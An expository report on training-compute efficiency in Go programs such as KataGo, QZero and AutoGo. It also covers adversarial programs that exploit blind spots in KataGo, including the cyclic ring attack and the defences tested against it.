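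Together, these two factors account for a factor of 3, which leaves slightly less than 2 to explain. The number of visits per move could easily account for that. Wu compared his mixed searches with fixed ones of 100 to 600 playouts, but ELF had copied AlphaGo Zero's 1,600. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested AlphaZero on 19×19 Go with 4, 16, 64 and 256 visits per move and found that it learned most efficiently with 16. The best number probably rises as the network improves, so 16 may be far too few for a superhuman bot, but using 1,600 from the first game looks wasteful.

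Wu also made smaller changes. KataGo averages several recent snapshots of its weights to get each new network. Its store of training positions grows from 250,000 to 22 million, so the nearly random early games drop out quickly. ELF instead kept the latest 500,000 games. Running on fewer than 30 GPUs may also have helped, because a run with thousands of machines plays many games before the network can learn from them.

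The fifty-fold reduction in compute can be explained without a hidden breakthrough. The split is a rough reconstruction, though, and confirming it would require adding KataGo's changes to ELF one by one over full-length runs.

### General and Go-specific gains

Wu classes four of the tested techniques as general: varying the visits, forced playouts with pruning, global pooling, and predicting the reply. Their factors multiply to 3.6. The factors for the two techniques that use knowledge of Go (the ownership and score targets, and the special inputs) multiply to 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the general techniques account for 57% of the measured gain. Growing the network is also a general technique, but it has no measured factor.

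The two groups aren't clearly separate. Chess has no territory, so the ownership target doesn't carry over directly, but Wu suggests that when a result depends on several smaller outcomes, predicting those as well should help the network find its mistakes. The general techniques also don't apply everywhere. Varying the number of visits, for example, is useful when a program learns a policy from search and a value from whole games, which most reinforcement learning doesn't do.

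Others have since used these ideas outside Go. The software index ecosyste.ms lists KataGomo, an adaptation of KataGo's code to Gomoku, Hex and other board games. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* pools information across the board in every second block, starts with smaller networks, and predicts the next search result with the same 15% weight as KataGo. It predicts how long the game will last instead of who will own each point.

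But that chess project doesn't measure how much each idea saves. Its developer, Bertil Braun, also doubts that the best settings carry over. He considered tuning on small Go boards because the games take little compute, but dropped the plan because the first player had a strong advantage and the value head learned too easily. He notes that a method for finishing more long Go games isn't necessarily the right one for chess. The factor of 3.6 was measured for Go, so it is at best a hint of the savings on other problems.

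### Whether this is still learning from scratch

KataGo learned from scratch by the usual definition, since it started from random weights and trained on no games by humans or other bots. It played Leela Zero and ELF only in tests.

Under a stricter reading, the program may be given only the rules, and KataGo is a borderline case. Liberties and ownership follow directly from the rules. Code can also work out ladders from the rules, but a person who knew Go had to decide that they were worth including as an input. The project calls its next run, which used the same kinds of inputs and targets, "semi-zero".

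Human games also influenced KataGo's design, although its weights contain nothing from them. Before KataGo, Wu trained networks on professional games, and according to the project's history, global pooling and the ownership target came directly out of those experiments.

Silver and colleagues set a higher standard with AlphaZero, which used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaGo Zero doesn't meet that standard, because it relied on the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. KataGo uses more knowledge of Go than AlphaGo Zero did, but both use some.

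Without the special inputs, the factor of 50 would be about 32, and without the ownership and score targets as well, about 20. These figures are approximate because they are based on slowdowns measured in two-day runs, but they suggest that KataGo would have needed far less compute than ELF even with no Go-specific help.

### ELF as the baseline

Wu had good reasons to compare KataGo with ELF. Facebook had released the network, so KataGo could play it. Both programs trained on V100s and ended with networks of about the same size, and ELF's developers had published the number of GPUs and the training games. The 20–0 record of ELF's prototype also allowed a comparison with human strength. Of all this, only the network's size and the number of games are available for AlphaGo Zero.

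The result depends heavily on that choice, as the next table shows. It uses 2×10^21 FLOP for KataGo.

| Baseline | Baseline FLOP | Ratio to KataGo | Evidence that KataGo was as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, final network | 6–9×10^22 | 30–45 | Won 60–64% of games in three matches |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 2.7×10^22 | 13 | Indirect, through ELF |
| AlphaZero, 34-hour run | 4–5×10^22 | 20–25 | Indirect, through ELF |
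| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 3.2×10^23 | 160 | None |

Tian and colleagues consider ELF "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks, which include the three-day AlphaGo Zero. If they are right, KataGo's reduction in compute relative to the original method was closer to 13-fold, because ELF took two to three times as much compute as the run it was replicating. If ELF was much stronger than the three-day AlphaGo Zero, 13 is too low. The two never played each other, so their relative strength is unknown.

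The ratio of 160 is the least well supported, because no published result shows that the 2019 KataGo was as strong as the 40-day AlphaGo Zero.

Wu estimates that KataGo cut training compute by a factor of 10 relative to Leela Zero. KataGo's final network was about as strong as Leela Zero's 200th at equal visits, a comparison that favours Leela Zero because its networks were larger. In a post on the Jane Street blog, Wu says his chart is probably biased in Leela Zero's favour overall, except for the earliest part of its run. The real factor at that level of play is therefore probably more than 10.

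## Cheaper training since 2020, and what it starts from

Anyone can download a KataGo network and have a superhuman Go program without training anything. This is not an algorithmic breakthrough, because KataGo's developers and volunteers already supplied the compute. Many recent bots fall between this case and AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. A training compute figure for such a bot means little unless the reader also knows what the training started from.

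The compute used in a from-scratch run can measure algorithmic progress because it includes all the compute behind the final network. For a warm start, which uses an existing bot's games, weights or moves, the reported figure includes only the compute the new run adds. That figure helps someone with a small budget, but it doesn't show how little compute would have been enough to train the existing bot.

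### Learning from a few visits

AlphaZero-style training spends most of its compute on search, so searching less saves compute, but this stops working with very few visits per search. The policy head learns to copy the search's visit counts, and four visits among hundreds of legal moves give very little information about which moves are good. If the search misses the better moves, the network can get worse.

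Gumbel AlphaZero, which Ivo Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, tackles this problem. It first draws a few different candidate moves at random, favouring those with high policy probabilities. To do so, it adds a random number g(a) from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability, and keeps the moves with the highest totals. Then it divides the visits among the candidates in rounds, dropping the worse half after each one. With 16 visits and four candidates, every candidate gets two visits, and the best two get four more each. The program plays the remaining candidate with the highest value of

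$$g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(Q(a))$$

Here P(a) is the policy's probability for move a, Q(a) is the value the search found for that move, and σ is an increasing function that sets how much the value counts. If the values are accurate, this choice is on average at least as good as a move drawn from the policy, no matter how small the search is.

The policy head's training target also changes, from visit counts to probabilities proportional to P(a) multiplied by e^σ(Q(a)). Moves the search never visited get a value based on the network's estimate for the whole position.

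Suppose the policy gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The search has only two visits, which show that A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.4. Visit counts would give a target of 0.50, 0 and 0.50, which punishes B for not having been tried and treats A and C as equally good. If σ multiplies values by 5 and B gets a default value of 0.1, the new target is 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. (These numbers are invented.)

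The method learned 9×9 Go with as few as two visits per move, where the older kind of search failed. With large searches, it only matched earlier results. It is therefore hard to estimate how much compute it would save on the full board, especially since KataGo already uses a small search on three quarters of its turns. Two visits also produce much weaker training targets than 1,600, so the reduction in compute is far less than 800-fold.

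### Starting games from useful positions

Self-play normally begins every game on an empty board. As a program improves, it uses more and more compute on positions it already plays well. Go-Exploit, a 2023 method by Alexandre Trudeau and Michael Bowling, saves positions from earlier games or searches and starts some new games from saved positions picked uniformly at random. It learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go.

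The regret-guided method of Tsai and colleagues instead looks for positions that the program misjudges. The regret of a position is the average squared gap between the search's values and the game's result *z*, from that position to the end:

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\left(V(s_i)-z\right)^2$$

If the program's evaluation of its position stays at +0.8 throughout and it then loses, the regret is about (0.8 + 1)², or 3.24. If it wins, the regret is about 0.04.

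Most positions have almost no regret, and the regret of a bad one falls quickly once the program has trained on it. This makes exact regret hard for a network to predict, so the team trained an extra output to rank positions by regret instead. The highest-ranked position from each game can enter a store of 100 positions. Half of new games start from a position in that store, and a position with twice the regret of another is 1,024 times as likely to be chosen.

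In one stored 9×9 position, White could win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other's stones. Within a few rounds of training, the program's win rate as White rose from 47% to over 90% on this position and from 47% to 85% on a similar one, so it had not just memorised one answer.

The team trained small networks on three games with 200 visits per move. Each run took about 150 hours on an RTX A6000 GPU.

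| Game | Elo lead over AlphaZero | Elo lead over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 |

Go-Exploit rated below plain AlphaZero in Go and Hex, but these ratings come from games against an earlier AlphaZero network, which may favor AlphaZero. Against outside programs, Go-Exploit did slightly better than AlphaZero in all three games. The regret-guided method did best on both measures. The team ran each experiment only twice.

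These gains equal those from a modest increase in training compute. If ten times the training adds 500 Elo points, as Jones found in Hex, 77 points equal a 1.4-fold increase. If it adds 220 points, as Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four, they equal a 2.2-fold increase. The extra outputs also made each round 25% slower with these small networks, although this slowdown falls to about 3% with 15 blocks.

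A second experiment tested whether the method still helps a strong program. The team started with a 15-block 9×9 network that had already trained for about 1,060 GPU-hours and won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. About 100 more GPU-hours of training with regret-guided starts raised its win rate to 78.2%. Continuing with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit instead made no real difference.

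That is encouraging, because efficiency gains often shrink as a program gets stronger. But nobody has shown the same gain on 19×19. KataGo also starts some games from random openings or modified positions from earlier games, so it may already get part of the benefit.

### QZero: training without search

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that trains without search. Its single network estimates the value of every legal move in a position. The policy comes directly from these estimates, so the program plays moves with higher estimated values more often.

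The network learns by making successive estimates agree. After a move, it is the opponent's turn, so the move should be worth about as much as the new position is bad for the opponent. Leaving out a term that encourages varied play, the target is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and s′ is the position after the move. Real results enter at the ends of games and gradually spread back to earlier positions. QZero needs roughly one network evaluation to produce each training position, against AlphaGo Zero's 1,600, and it can keep learning from old games in a store of 150 million positions.

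This reverses the usual split of hardware. QZero used one RTX 2080 Ti GPU to play games and six to learn from them.

The approach is weak at the start of training because the network's targets are its own estimates, which are meaningless at that point. Three attempts to train this way failed because the network's outputs collapsed to the same value. Liu and Wang then added a first stage in which the target for every move was the final result of its game, and all three attempts with this stage succeeded.

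Training lasted five months, including two spent partly on adjusting settings. QZero then played people on an online server, without using search, and settled at 5 dan on a scale that goes up to 9 dan. Liu and Wang put this at an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100 and describe it as comparable to AlphaGo.

That comparison covers only the networks, without search. The AlphaGo that beat professionals used search, and Liu and Wang rate top professionals at 3,600 to 3,800. They rate AlphaGo without search at about 2,200, but the 2016 AlphaGo paper rates its policy network alone at 1,517. Their figure is close to that paper's rating for a version that used search but no rollouts, so they probably mixed up the two versions. With the lower figure, the comparison would favour QZero, though a server rank converts only loosely to AlphaGo's scale.

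Search would make QZero stronger, but Liu and Wang haven't tested how much. If a value network, rollouts and search added as much as they did for the original AlphaGo, QZero would reach about 3,400, which is still below the best professionals.

QZero trained on seven 2080 Ti GPUs for 150 days, or about 25,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as KataGo's 19-day run. A 2080 Ti peaks at about 13 trillion FLOP per second in single precision and 54 trillion with its half-precision units. At 33% utilisation, QZero used between 4×10^20 and 1.6×10^21 FLOP. KataGo probably became superhuman after about 6×10^20 FLOP of training, when using a large search at play time.

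QZero shows that a program can learn strong amateur Go from scratch without search, but not that this saves compute. QZero was still improving steadily when it was tested. Liu and Wang leave open whether learning or search uses compute more efficiently.

### What one machine can do now

Better engineering has also made small from-scratch runs more productive. In September 2026, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reported a chess program trained from random weights in two and a half days on one eight-GPU machine, or 480 GPU-hours. Its network has 6.3 million parameters. With 100,000 search steps per move, which take under five seconds, the program reached a rating of 3,251 against fixed-strength versions of the engine Stockfish.

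Much of the work went into keeping the GPUs busy. The search runs in fast compiled code, the program batches positions from many games together, and half of the self-play processes keep running while the network trains. Chess has a smaller board and different tactics, so the result can't be converted into a figure for superhuman Go. But a similar effort on Go would no longer need a large laboratory.

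### KataGo's continued training

KataGo has kept training since 2019. Its next run, g170, lasted about five months and ended in June 2020. According to the project's history, improved methods helped it learn faster than the 19-day run, and it finished more than 700 Elo points stronger. It also produced a 10-block network that nearly matched the previous year's best 15-block network, though a 15-block network needs about 3.4 times as much compute per evaluation.

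KataGo's current public run began on 28 November 2020, continuing from the end of g170. Volunteers generate the games on their own GPUs. By November 2026, the training site listed 1,520 contributors, 106 million training games and 5.4 billion training positions. It was still receiving about 400,000 games a week.

The site gives no compute total, but the number of positions allows a rough one. Late in the 2019 run, each saved position took about 1,600 visits, or perhaps 900 network evaluations after allowing for reuse. If that still holds and a 40-block network is typical, the public run has used

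$$5.4\times10^{9} \times 900 \times 3.3\times10^{10} \approx 1.6\times10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

This estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, because the networks and search settings have changed several times. Even so, KataGo's volunteers have probably used about 80 times as much compute as the 19-day run, and perhaps half as much as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Today's KataGo has therefore taken a lot of compute to train, although its 2019 version took little.

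The extra compute has gone into making a superhuman program stronger, so it doesn't show how much less compute it now takes to reach the original superhuman level. Changes to the network give better evidence of efficiency. Volunteers began generating games with a 60-block network in January 2022. A year later, the project released an 18-block network of a new design that was about as strong as the 60-block ones and faster to run. A larger 28-block network, released in May 2024, ran about as slowly as the 60-block networks, but early tests suggested it would beat the 18-block ones even with equal thinking time.

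In July 2026 KataGo added support for transformers, the network design behind large language models. A transformer layer can relate any two points on the board directly, not just neighbouring ones. The project describes its transformers as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. In late August it began switching self-play to them, and by November one was its strongest reliably rated network. In September the developers said training problems were probably still limiting the transformers.

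KataGo's main rating chart compares networks at equal visits, which favours large, slow ones. The site's suggested correction is around 150 to 250 Elo points for each doubling of speed. A network that is 300 points stronger at equal visits but takes twice as long would then be 50 to 150 points stronger at equal time.

That figure describes compute at play time. A more efficient network should also reduce training compute, since self-play consists mostly of network evaluations, but the project hasn't published a from-scratch run that measures the reduction. The new transformers also benefited from years of existing games.

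The same is true of two other strong networks that the site added in 2026, both from a contributor working with the company ZhiziGo. The first, a 28-block network, was trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Reusing stored games this way can save almost all the compute a run would otherwise need.

### AutoGo

The best-known cheap Go bot of 2026, Eric Jang's AutoGo, also relied on KataGo. Jang built it with a grant of about $10,000 in computing from Prime Intellect. He says he spent about $4,000 on exploratory research and $3,000 on the final run, and kept some of the rest for hosting the bot. AI coding assistants ran most of the experiments, more than 200 of them in four months.

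Jang lists AutoGo at 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with 12,000 for KataGo. He calls AutoGo's results preliminary and says he is rerunning experiments to validate them. The 3,000 hours are consistent with the final run's $3,000 cost at a rental price of $1 an hour, and presumably exclude exploration.

#### How it trained

AutoGo's website describes the bot as trained from self-play. In the interview, Jang says more specifically that he reached a strong level through best-response training against KataGo's networks. Best-response training, in its basic form, keeps the opponent fixed and rewards the new program only for beating it. AutoGo therefore had a superhuman opponent from the start, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which had to create its own.

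Jang acknowledges this advantage. He says doing something first always takes much more compute than catching up, because latecomers can use distillation and other "crutches". In his comparison, he marks AlphaGo Zero and KataGo as trained from scratch, but not AutoGo.

Jang was still working on a from-scratch version when he gave the interview. The AutoGo repository contains a training loop from 26 April 2026 that uses only self-play, but it doesn't list the loop's playing strength. There is no public sign that this run has succeeded, so there is not yet a figure for training AutoGo from scratch.

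#### The win rate against KataGo

AutoGo's opponent was the 40-block ZhiziGo network, which the repository calls KataGo's latest stable release. KataGo has since moved on to transformers.

| AutoGo's colour | Games | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 55 | 42 | 76% |
| White | 49 | 38 | 78% |
| Total | 104 | 80 | 77% |

The 95% confidence interval for the total is 68% to 84%. AutoGo's lead is 209 Elo points, with an interval of about 130 to 290. Chance alone therefore can't explain the result, provided the games differed from one another.

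The bigger omission is the search settings, which Jang doesn't give with the result. By KataGo's rule of thumb, doubling a program's speed adds about 209 points, so twice as much search for AutoGo could account for its entire lead. If KataGo played with little or no search, the match would be even weaker evidence of how AutoGo compares with KataGo at full strength. A program that trains only to beat KataGo may also win by exploiting errors that other opponents don't make.

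Jang dates the match to 6 April 2026, but his log shows more training runs later that month, so the network that won 80 games may not be the one that took 3,000 GPU-hours.

#### The compute in FLOP

AutoGo used a quarter of KataGo's GPU-hours, but on much faster chips. The repository shows RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, which peak at roughly 3.6×10^14 and 5×10^14 FLOP per second in half precision. That is about three to four times as fast as KataGo's V100s. At 33% utilisation, 3,000 GPU-hours on these cards is 1.3×10^21 to 1.8×10^21 FLOP.

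| Program | GPU-hours | Chips | Estimated FLOP | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2019 | 12,300 | V100 | 2×10^21 | Random weights |
| QZero | 25,000 | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.4–1.6×10^21 | Random weights |
| AutoGo | 3,000 | RTX 6000 Ada and PRO 6000 | 1.3–1.8×10^21 | KataGo networks as opponents |

On these numbers, AutoGo used almost as many FLOP as KataGo's 2019 run, even though it had a superhuman opponent to learn from. AutoGo's true total may be much lower, since Jang used small networks and a simple training loop, which can leave fast chips idle. He gives neither the utilisation nor the number of games, so the total can't be checked by counting operations. The match may also mean that AutoGo is far stronger than the 2019 KataGo, in which case equal compute would still be an improvement for a newcomer.

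AutoGo's total excludes the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to produce KataGo's recent networks. Counting all of that compute toward AutoGo would be unfair, since KataGo exists anyway and thousands of people use it. But leaving it out means the total covers only the compute needed to catch up with KataGo when KataGo is already available, and the total would be very different if KataGo did not exist.

#### Whether KataGo's techniques still matter

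Jang began the project wondering whether faster GPUs had made KataGo's techniques unnecessary. His tentative answer is that many of them now matter less than finding a strong opponent quickly. He says that neither the choice between transformers and older networks nor the number of visits made much difference. A simple loop that alternates between playing and training can replace a complicated system that does both at once. He also did not need KataGo's extra training targets when starting from a strong program.

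Faster GPUs make simple methods more practical by lowering the time and price of a training run, but they don't reduce the number of operations. That number may even rise, because someone who can finish a run in a weekend may reasonably skip a technique that would save 30%.

The strong opponent matters more for interpreting Jang's results. Learning from a superhuman program gives a bot much of what it would learn from KataGo's ownership and score targets, so Jang's finding that the targets were unnecessary doesn't show that a from-scratch run could do without them.

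Jang's finding on network design may also depend on scale. Despite much effort, he couldn't get transformers to beat older networks on a small budget, though he notes that transformers generally need more data. KataGo, which had billions of positions to train on, switched to transformers a few months later.

Jang did find some ways to save compute that could help a from-scratch run. The most promising is to train on 9×9 boards first and then move to 19×19, with a network that handles both. A 9×9 board has 22% as many points, so each evaluation takes about 22% as much compute and a game has roughly 22% as many moves. At equal visits per move, a 9×9 game therefore takes about a twentieth of the compute of a 19×19 game. Training on small boards also teaches the value head to judge finished positions, which the search needs before it can improve anything else. KataGo already mixes board sizes,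 so this too may overlap with existing savings.

In another experiment, he took random positions from stored games and searched them again with the current network. This keeps the GPU fully occupied, because the program doesn't have to wait for each game to reach its next move. It worked moderately well, but it used some of the compute on positions that the improved program would never reach.

Jang calls his conclusions a "preliminary vibe guess", and he hasn't published a comparison that isolates each technique. A convincing test would be to train one network with his simple recipe and another with KataGo's, both from random weights and with the same number of FLOP, then play each against an unrelated bot using the same amount of search.

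## Checking whether a winning bot is strong or has found an exploit

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program that won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any professional. But the program lost to a novice on the research team and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, on the Go server KGS. A high win rate against one opponent, such as AutoGo's 77% against KataGo, is therefore not enough to show that a bot is strong.

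A win can be misleading because the test software has a bug, the scoring rules differ from the ones a program was built for, or the challenger has learned to exploit a blind spot in the reference opponent.

### Bugs in the test

A program learns to do whatever the training software records as a win, even if nobody intended it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a training run in which games stopped at 900 moves and the software scored the board as it stood. The program learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the limit, which could turn a losing position into a recorded win. At one point 59% of its games ended this way. The share fell to 22% when the researchers counted such games as losses, and to zero when they penalized them more than any normal loss.

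A patch can also create a bug. To stop KataGo from passing too early, the researchers barred it from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory it had completely secured. But in a seki, or standoff, the right move is often to pass. In one position KataGo was ahead by 8.5 points and needed only to pass to win. The patched version had to play in the seki instead, lost its stones there and would have lost by 25.5 points. One program learned to set up such positions repeatedly, and it beat the patched KataGo but lost to the unpatched version.

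Even an ordinary setting can affect whether a strategy works. Another program opened its games by passing several times. When it did this as Black, KataGo could have passed too and won at once, because White starts with komi. A KataGo option that discourages early passing kept it from doing so. With the option off, the strategy no longer worked when the program played Black.

Resignation and early stopping can hide an exploit. In many of the games below, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost. Test software that stops a game once one side's estimate reaches 99%, and awards that side the win, would have given these games to KataGo.

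### Training against a frozen KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* used a form of best-response training for its attacks. It froze one KataGo network and trained a new program, the adversary, on games against that network. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the goal was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary's tree search also differed from a normal one by using KataGo's policy network, instead of the adversary's own, to choose moves at positions where KataGo was to play. The adversary could therefore query a copy of its opponent during the game, although it never had access to the network's weights.

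The adversary started from random weights, so at first it would have lost every game against a strong KataGo. It first trained against an early, weak KataGo network and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it reached the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search. The adversary's network was small, with six blocks.

### The pass attack

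The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, which played without search. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days on V100s, or 0.13% of the researchers' estimate for training KataGo.

The adversary won by claiming one corner and scattering weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo could easily have captured most of those stones, as the team's web page *Pass attack* explains, but it passed first. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary got its corner, while KataGo got nothing for empty areas that still had enemy stones in them. On average, KataGo's network predicted a 135-point win just before these games ended, but KataGo lost by 86 points.

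The researchers reject the explanation that KataGo lost merely because of a disagreement over rules, even though two human players would have removed the stray stones and given KataGo the game. KataGo receives the scoring rules as an input, it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, and the options that make it pass like a human were off. The rules were also slightly more favorable to KataGo than basic Tromp-Taylor, because the software removed stones stranded among groups that the opponent could never capture.

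KataGo made a real error under rules it had trained for, but the adversary's wins depended entirely on how the software scored unfinished positions. Requiring both sides to capture dead stones before the final passes removes the exploit. With the patch that delayed passing, KataGo won all 1,600 games against this adversary.

A little search also stops the attack. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly. It could no longer win once KataGo used 32 visits per move.

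Another reason a KataGo network without search is a poor reference opponent is that it can lose to scripts that play random moves. The researchers wrote one that plays random legal moves near the edge of the board. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against the 2022 network without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to a script that played random moves anywhere. None of the scripts worked well once KataGo had four visits.

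### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. It also beat the normal KataGo, even with very large searches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

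The attack starts with a small group of the adversary's stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that connect into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could save its stones by capturing the small group inside or by breaking out, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring.

In one typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and started to surround KataGo's ring at about move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a person who had played for a few months might find.

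No scoring rule would change the winner of such a game, because the adversary really does capture the stones.

Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which the researchers first estimated at 14% of KataGo's total. They later raised their estimate for KataGo, which lowered the share to 10%. The attack used little compute compared with KataGo's long public run, but over four times as much as the entire 19-day run of 2019. A snapshot from about halfway through the adversary's training already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

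### Why KataGo misjudges rings

A group's safety depends partly on its liberties. Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts them by passing information from stone to stone along the group. In a ring, the information can return to where it started, and the network may then count the same liberties again, so a ring with five liberties could look as if it had ten or fifteen. KataGo's inputs mark groups with three liberties or fewer, but a ring can be beyond saving well before it is down to three.

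To test whether the ring shape itself matters, the researchers changed a stone or two to break the ring without affecting which groups were alive or what the best move was. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The difference between positions with and without the ring was clearest in a few channels of layer 26, and training on ring positions changed the same channels.

This doesn't prove Wu's explanation, because the vision transformer from the 2024 experiments has the same weakness even though it mixes information differently. In one 11×11 position with a ring, it gave White an 80% chance of winning although Black was winning. When one stone was changed to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 2%. The researchers therefore suspect self-play training. Rings are rare in normal games, and a program playing itself may seldom meet an opponent that can punish the error.

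Search could make up for the network's error, but the adversary learned to set traps that take longer to close. KataGo's last chance to save the ring came on average 6.4 moves before the capture when it used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before when it used ten million. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language summary of the 2024 work, also suspects that the newer attacks delay the collapse beyond what the network can detect.

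More search often helps, but not always. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten losing positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary. In five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### Other bots and human attackers

If KataGo alone had this weakness, testing the winning bot against a second bot would expose the exploit. The cyclic adversary did much worse against bots it hadn't trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, but a beginner-level player would normally win none of these games.

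Those bots may still misjudge rings despite the low win rates. During these games, the adversary's search predicted its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, so the predictions were often wrong. A person could adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. According to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records, he also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest available on KGS. He lost the 15th despite capturing the ring, because he was already too far behind. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a professional beat anyone.

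Other players have repeated the attack. *Vision transformer*, another of the team's pages, lists ELF, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the bots the attack works on. Testing a challenger against several bots is therefore useful but not sufficient to show that it is strong, because programs trained by self-play can share a weakness.

Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and the pass adversary by more than 250. Both adversaries were at a disadvantage because they chose moves as if he would play like KataGo, but the researchers doubt that an accurate model of his play would have helped them much.

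### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary no longer won any of its 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests this defence on later networks, along with two others. In the first new defence, an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the second, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network with the vision transformer and trained it from scratch. Every defended bot lost to some newly trained adversary:

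| Defended bot | Attack | Bot's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the bot's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
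| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last share is so high because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the adversary's total includes the original attack on KataGo.

The gift attack is a different kind of exploit. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture, so a group that should have died survives. The team's page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which this happens twice and reverses the result. The attack quickly becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, and it won no games against the 2022 KataGo or the vision transformer.

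Defending against a known attack was easy. Adding positions from the first two attacks in the table to KataGo's training cut the gift attack's win rate from 91% to zero, and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But training an existing adversary for only 293 more GPU-days produced the larger-ring version, which beat the May 2024 network. These variants look almost the same to a person, and someone who can defend against one can defend against them all.

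In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. The defence also made KataGo about 107 Elo points weaker in normal play. The vision transformer became more vulnerable as it got stronger in training, so greater strength alone doesn't seem to remove the vulnerability.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternates the two. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes the resulting network as more robust on ring positions than a similar convolutional one, but still vulnerable.

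There seem to be no published attacks on KataGo's newer 28-block networks or on the transformers it adopted in 2026. Unlike the transformer in the 2024 experiment, the new ones were trained on years of data that includes ring positions. They could be much harder to exploit, but the record of earlier fixes is a reason to test this before assuming it.

### KataGo against perfect play

Adversaries look for positions they can reach where KataGo plays worst. Another way to measure KataGo's errors is to compare its moves with perfect play. This is possible in some endgames that split into small independent areas, because a program can solve each area exactly and combine the results.

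*Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to test an 18-block KataGo network from 2023. The hardest test set was 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single small error loses the game. With 100 visits, KataGo found a correct move in 74% of the problems.

The solver also played out some of these endgames, and every position along the way was used as a new starting point. KataGo chose a correct first move in 98% of those positions with 100 visits. When it played them to the end against the solver with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 91%, because it had to avoid errors on every move. It won every match on a second, easier set.

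More search didn't always help. In one problem, KataGo never settled on the only winning move, even after more than 200,000 visits. In another, it chose a winning move with a moderate search but switched to a losing one with a larger search. Many of its errors involved long corridors of territory where several moves have almost the same value.

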